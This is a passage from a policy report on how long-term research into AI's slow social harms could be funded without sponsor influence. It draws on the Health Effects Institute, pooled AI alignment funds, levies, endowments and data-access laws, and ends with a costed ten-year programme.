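| Would the people providing the money lose out if the results hurt AI companies? | Probably not directly, since Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake | Some would, because AI companies provide part of the money |
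| Can anyone with such an interest choose the topic or the recipient? | Probably not, though Coefficient has personal ties to Anthropic | Less easily than in a company's own programme, because a government institute runs the fund |
| Can anyone except the researchers delay or block publication? | Depends on the grant agreement, and on OpenAI's terms when it supplies the evidence | Depends on the grant agreement |
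| Do the researchers need this funder's next grant to continue? | Probably, at Redwood's current size | Less so for academics with permanent posts |

Redwood does well on the first question and badly on the last. Few other funders could replace the $70 million or more that Coefficient has since promised it. Redwood has little reason to protect OpenAI's share price but a strong reason to keep Coefficient's confidence. If Coefficient later depends on donors from Anthropic, that dependence could matter even though neither Redwood nor Coefficient owns any shares.

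The Alignment Project has more company money but spreads it more thinly. The $7.5 million announced in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* is about a fifth of the £27 million pool, at $1.30 to the pound. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, but the amounts aren't public, so outsiders can't calculate the companies' total share. The AI Security Institute announced 60 awards in the first round, which would average at most £450,000 each. A professor with a permanent university post could keep working after losing an award of that size, but might have to let a research assistant go.

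A reader can answer most of these questions from public information, but usually not the one about publication. Funders could answer that one by publishing their grant agreements, or at least the clauses on who sees results before release and who can block publication.

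## Which funding arrangements could protect long studies from their sponsors?

A long study is safest when its sponsors commit the money before anyone knows the results and have no say in who does the work or what the researchers publish. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American body that studies air pollution, has worked roughly this way since 1980, although it typically gets half its money from companies whose products it studies. It is the best precedent for AI, but its sponsors can still leave. Air pollution researchers also have an advantage that AI researchers lack, since they can measure a city's air without a car maker's permission.

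The table compares HEI with other arrangements that exist or that people have proposed for AI.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the studies | Who holds the data | Who decides on publication | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | US government and vehicle makers | An independent committee | The researchers, with access for the institute | The institute, which publishes everything | About five years at a time |
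| Alignment Project | Governments, AI companies and charities | The UK's AI Security Institute | Depends on the project | Depends on the grant agreement | One round at a time |
| Compulsory levy | Companies, by law | Whoever the law names | Usually the companies | Depends on the grant agreement | As long as the law lasts |
| Spending quota | Each company | The company | The company | The company | As long as the quota lasts |
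| Endowed institute | Donors, in advance | Its own scholars | The institute, but without company records | Its own scholars | Ten years or more |
| Meta's 2020 election studies | Meta | Academics and Meta together | Meta | The academics | One project |

### The Health Effects Institute

HEI grew out of distrust between vehicle companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1977, the Clean Air Act began to require the companies to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, describes what followed as "dueling, defensive science". The two sides then set up HEI as a non-profit organisation whose results both might accept. Greenbaum was HEI's president, so this is an insider's account.

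HEI protects its studies from sponsors mainly through how it appoints people. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of its board, but the board appoints two scientific committees without their approval. The Research Committee selects studies through open competition and oversees them. A separate Review Committee examines the finished work and writes a commentary, which HEI publishes with the results. Sponsors can suggest priorities for each five-year plan but have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies.

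HEI has other rules that would suit research on slow AI harms. According to Greenbaum's testimony to Congress, *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (2012), no current employee of a sponsor can sit on the board. Every major project needs a statistical plan before it begins, and at least two biostatisticians take part in each review. HEI's contracts let it see all the underlying data. It publishes studies whether or not they find an effect, and takes no position on policy. Greenbaum explains that if it did, people might think its later results were meant to support those positions.

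HEI's rules protect much better against sponsors burying a finding than against sponsors influencing which questions are studied. Suppose AI companies funded a similar body, and one of its trials found that an assistant made people lonelier. The assistant's maker could not have chosen a friendlier research team, and it could not shelve the result. But it could have argued, when the body was setting its five-year priorities, that loneliness mattered less than some other subject.

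### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known project shows how outsiders can check a long study without making private data public. Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that the risk of death was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a difference of 17%. In 1997, the EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles in the air.

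The limits were controversial, and some critics insisted that the data behind them should be public, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to a team that HEI would choose, according to HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000).

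HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board that included interested parties suggested questions for the team to examine. A different panel reviewed the results.

Krewski's team audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It put the increase in risk at 28% for the Six Cities study and 18% for the larger one, very close to the published figures. It then tested whether the findings held when it added variables and changed the statistical methods. Most of these changes made little difference, but some did. When the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities study, the association became much weaker, though it remained statistically significant. In the larger study, the association with fine particles shrank when the team took sulphur dioxide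 into account.

The reviewers concluded that the association was fairly robust, but warned that no single study of this kind could establish that pollution caused the deaths. This was more useful than a simple pass or fail because regulators learned which assumptions mattered.

A company and its critics could settle a dispute over chatbot records in the same way. Conversations about marriages or mental illness are at least as private as medical records, so researchers can't post them online, but a neutral body could let a new team analyse them on secure computers. However, the Six Cities reanalysis came out seven years after the original paper, and an assistant might go through dozens of versions in that time. The reanalysis also didn't end the argument for good. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that Congress and the EPA aggressively scrutinised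 the original study on the grounds that it relied on "so-called secret science".

### HEI's weaknesses

HEI was slow to produce results. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that HEI had completed only four of its 49 projects after about six years. The auditors still thought the work was of high quality and saw no reason to stop funding it. The EPA considered at least 44% of the research highly relevant to current policy. The auditors' evidence that people trusted HEI came from officials at its sponsors, the EPA and the industry.

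Sponsors' staff may also be closer to the work than the rules suggest. ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute are among the sponsors of HEI's newer oil and gas programme, HEI Energy, which says that all its research is "selected, overseen, and reviewed independently" of its sponsors. But the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the programme's outside peer reviewers, including one employee each from ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the EPA. The list doesn't show what they reviewed or whether they changed anything. An AI research body could avoid suspicion of sponsor influence by publishing the comments of any reviewer who works for a sponsor.

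Money is a more serious problem. The EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015–2020, or about $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). In the year to June 2025, the agency's grant for air pollution research fell to $2.2 million, from $4.3 million a year earlier. Industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, so the balance shifted towards industry. The EPA's contracts for energy research more than doubled, to $5.1 million, but that money was for a different programme.

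HEI spent $15.7 million that year, $2.5 million more than it received. It ended the year with net assets of $5.9 million, less than five months' spending, and donors had restricted the use of almost two-thirds of this. Multi-year grants from the American government can also end without warning. The 19th (2025) reports that the Trump administration cancelled a researcher's grant to study how heat and air pollution affect children's health when one year of work remained.

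The AI industry might find it harder to copy HEI because it has fewer large companies. In 2000, 28 manufacturers and marketers of vehicles and engines shared their industry's half of HEI's costs, so none needed to pay very much. If five AI companies paid equal shares, losing one would remove 20% of the industry's contribution.

### Pooled funds

The Alignment Project mixes money in a similar way, but a government body chooses the research. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and its first 60 awards went to projects in eight countries. According to the UK AI Security Institute, its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, AI companies and philanthropists. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the institute oversees project selection, and that OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects win.

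That promise doesn't prevent OpenAI from leaving. If it gave nothing to a later round of the same size and nobody replaced the money, the fund would lose about a fifth of its total, or 12 average grants. The institute's staff would know this when they chose projects, even if OpenAI never mentioned it. They also test AI companies' models, which gives them another reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

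A fund could reduce its contributors' influence by collecting money for several funding rounds in advance. It could also publish outside reviewers' scores for each proposal, so readers could see whether strong proposals about a contributor's products were repeatedly rejected.

Schmidt Sciences' call for research on interactions among AI agents, worth up to $10 million, raises a related problem because Google DeepMind is one of the partners. DeepMind develops AI agents, so its staff's expertise could help in judging proposals. But if they helped to score them, they could, perhaps unintentionally, favour theoretical work over tests that might embarrass the company. Applicants should ask whether any partner's staff score proposals or see results early.

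### Levies and quotas

Both arrangements above let a company stop paying when it dislikes the results, but a compulsory levy does not. Britain now charges licensed gambling companies such a levy and spends some of the proceeds on research into gambling harm.

A similar levy on AI companies could be very small. If it covered $100 billion of annual revenue, a rate of 0.012% would raise $12 million a year. A company could not reduce its bill by complaining about a study. It could lobby the government to abolish the levy, but this would give it no advantage over its rivals, who would also stop paying.

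The main danger is that a levy replaces dependence on companies with dependence on politicians. A minister could spend the proceeds on AI training courses, or give them to an agency whose job is to promote the industry. A law could make this harder by naming an independent research body and fixing its share, but a later government could change the law. Income would rise and fall with sales, and the levy would raise little from models that people download for free. Legislators would also have to decide which companies count as AI developers.

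A spending quota gives outsiders less power than the levy above, though it could involve far more money. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. If that budget were $9 billion, a company would spend at least $3 billion a year, 250 times as much as the levy.

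The company would still decide how to spend the $3 billion quota. The safety research listed in the paper includes making models more reliable in unfamiliar situations and harder to fool, which customers also want, so a company could meet much of the quota by relabelling work it would have done anyway. The list also includes assessing risks "in a societal context", so research on slow harms would count, but the quota would not require it. The company could spend all $3 billion without following a single user for a year, and it would keep the data and decide what to publish.

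Besides the quota, Bengio and colleagues want regulators to give outside auditors deep access to the most advanced models and to make developers show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. A government could combine the quota with outside oversight by requiring companies to hand part of the quota to an independent body. If the company above handed over 1% of its $3 billion, it would provide $30 million a year.

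### Paying in advance

A sponsor can't threaten to withhold money it has already given. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes an institute that would work on the basic concepts of AI governance for at least a decade. It would have about 14 resident scholars, a budget of roughly $12 million a year and an endowment that its donors could not take back.

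Wallsten, who runs the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, supports the design with examples of how other bodies have failed:

- The US AI Safety Institute was part of a government agency, and lost its original mission within about eighteen months of its creation.
- The University of Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, even though the institute's funding had not disappeared.
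- The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely paid for, mostly produces guidance that its members can agree on.

Relying on a single donor is also risky, even if the donor means well. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, addressed this risk with an irrevocable trust of $280 million. Wallsten considers the trust a partial solution because the board is linked only to Meta.

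An endowment needs a lot of money at the start. If an institute spends 4% of its endowment each year, it needs $300 million to provide $12 million a year permanently. A fund that is meant to run out after ten years is much cheaper. If its investments earn r above inflation and it spends B at the start of each year for n years, it needs

E = B × (1 + r) × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r.

With B at $12 million, r at 3% and n at ten years, E is about $105 million.

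Donors may reasonably worry that an endowment protects poor work as well as good work. Wallsten warns that researchers with no clear problem to solve can't always tell important questions from merely interesting ones, and that institutions tend to drift towards whatever is easy to measure. He also notes that founders have the most influence at the start, when they choose the board and write the mandate. An AI company could therefore give away its money irrevocably and still leave a board with little interest in studying its products.

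Another advantage of the proposed institute is that it would not need private data from AI companies, because it would examine governments, companies and their incentives. Researchers who want to know how people's conversations with an assistant change over five years would find it harder to do without such data.

### Getting the data

A company can partly protect a study from its influence while keeping its data, as Meta did with studies of the 2020 US election. Academics worked with Meta's researchers to study Facebook and Instagram, and registered their analyses in advance. Meta did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the papers' content. But Meta's employees handled the raw data, which the academics could not freely explore.

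These were good safeguards against a company that wants to change a conclusion. They did less to help the academics learn what data they could ask for, since Meta's staff knew far more about which records existed. The project also needed Meta's agreement, and Meta could decline the next one. For a study lasting several years, researchers would need a right to the data that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

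Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. The European Commission designates these services, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator, not the company, decides whether to approve a researcher. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research and promise to make the results freely available.

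The law fits AI assistants awkwardly because legislators wrote it for services that spread users' posts or search the web, and a private conversation with an assistant is not quite either. Regulators could more easily apply it to an assistant built into a large social network than to a separate app, which would probably have to qualify as a search engine first. Even then, there might be a dispute over whether the right covers ordinary conversations or only searches. The EU could settle this by extending Article 40 to assistants by name.

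A researcher could use Article 40 to request existing records, but not to make a company run an experiment, such as switching off memory for half of its users. The company could also collect less data, or delete it before anyone asked for it. Researchers would therefore still need volunteers who share their own conversations, and sometimes a company's voluntary help.

### A ten-year programme

One programme could combine several of these protections. For example, three funders, such as a government, a foundation and a pool of AI companies, could each pay $4 million a year. They would agree on a board, as HEI's sponsors do, and then have no role in choosing studies. The costs below are illustrative and in constant prices.

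| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Repeated surveys and skill tests of 10,000 people, at $250 each | $2.50 million |
| A year-long randomised trial with 4,480 recruits, at $500 each | $2.24 million |
| Scripted tests of 13 new versions of assistants, at $20,000 each | $0.26 million |
| 16 research staff, at $150,000 each | $2.40 million |
| Secure storage for conversations and test results | $0.60 million |
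| Selecting, managing and reviewing studies | $2.56 million |
| Administration and publication | $1.44 million |
| **Total** | **$12.00 million** |

The cost of selecting, managing and reviewing studies is estimated at 32 cents for every dollar spent on the five items above it, based on what HEI spent per dollar of studies in its main research programme in 2024–25. Independence is therefore expensive, and this estimate may be too low, because HEI spent another 45 cents per dollar on publication and communication alone.

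The repeated surveys would show how people change as they use AI more or less, and the trials would test whether AI caused those changes. The board could combine three years of trial money to follow one set of participants for that long. It could also pause the trials for a year without much damage. A missed survey would leave a permanent gap, so the reserve should go to the surveys first.

A reserve of about $10 million would keep a reduced programme running for two years with no income. In an emergency, the programme could continue with only the surveys, data storage, half the research staff and half the administration, which would cost $5.02 million a year. With the reserve, the whole programme would cost $130 million.

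Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of dropping out before each new year. A programme with one funder would have a 39% chance of keeping it for all ten years (0.9⁹). With three funders who decide independently, the chance of keeping all three is only 6%, but the chance of keeping at least one is 77%. One funder's $4 million would almost cover the emergency budget, and the reserve could make up the difference for nearly ten years. The 77% chance would be lower if a fall in AI shares could ruin two of the funders at once.

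Researchers would register their analyses by publishing their main question and method before each round of data collection. Li and colleagues argue that a study must specify an adverse outcome. Researchers might therefore register the change in people's scores on an unaided reasoning test after one year as their main result, and define a fall of 0.1 standard deviations as harm. If there were 24 reasonable ways to analyse the data, they would choose one in advance and publish the results of the other 23 alongside it. They could add questions in later years, but only before seeing the relevant results.

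The programme would publish a full report within nine months of each round, whatever the results, with a commentary by reviewers who had no part in the work. Sponsors would see the report on the same day as everyone else. A company that had supplied data could ask the researchers to remove trade secrets or personal details, but an independent reviewer would decide on each request within 30 days, and the report would list every removal.

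In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute normally paid its Challenge Fund grants at the end of a project, once it had approved a final evaluation report. A funder could have good reasons to check that the work is complete, but researchers waiting for their money may be reluctant to write something it will dislike. The programme would pay when researchers submitted a report that followed the registered plan, whatever its findings.

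If a company disputed a result, it could pay for a reanalysis on the programme's secure computers. The board would choose the team, as HEI's panel did for the Six Cities study.

**Changing models.** Survey participants would use whatever assistants they liked, but each trial would use a fixed version that the supplier was contracted to keep running for the year. If a new release changed an assistant's score on the scripted tests by more than a registered amount, the board would spend the next year's trial money on that release.

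The programme might still spend $130 million on the wrong questions, because people in 2036 may use AI in ways that a survey designed in 2026 barely covers. HEI deals with this by writing a new plan every five years, but its funding comes up for renewal at the same time, which lets sponsors leave. The AI programme could review its questions after five years without reopening its funding. The board could then drop a study that was no longer useful, but the money would stay in the programme, so no sponsor would save anything by getting a study cancelled.
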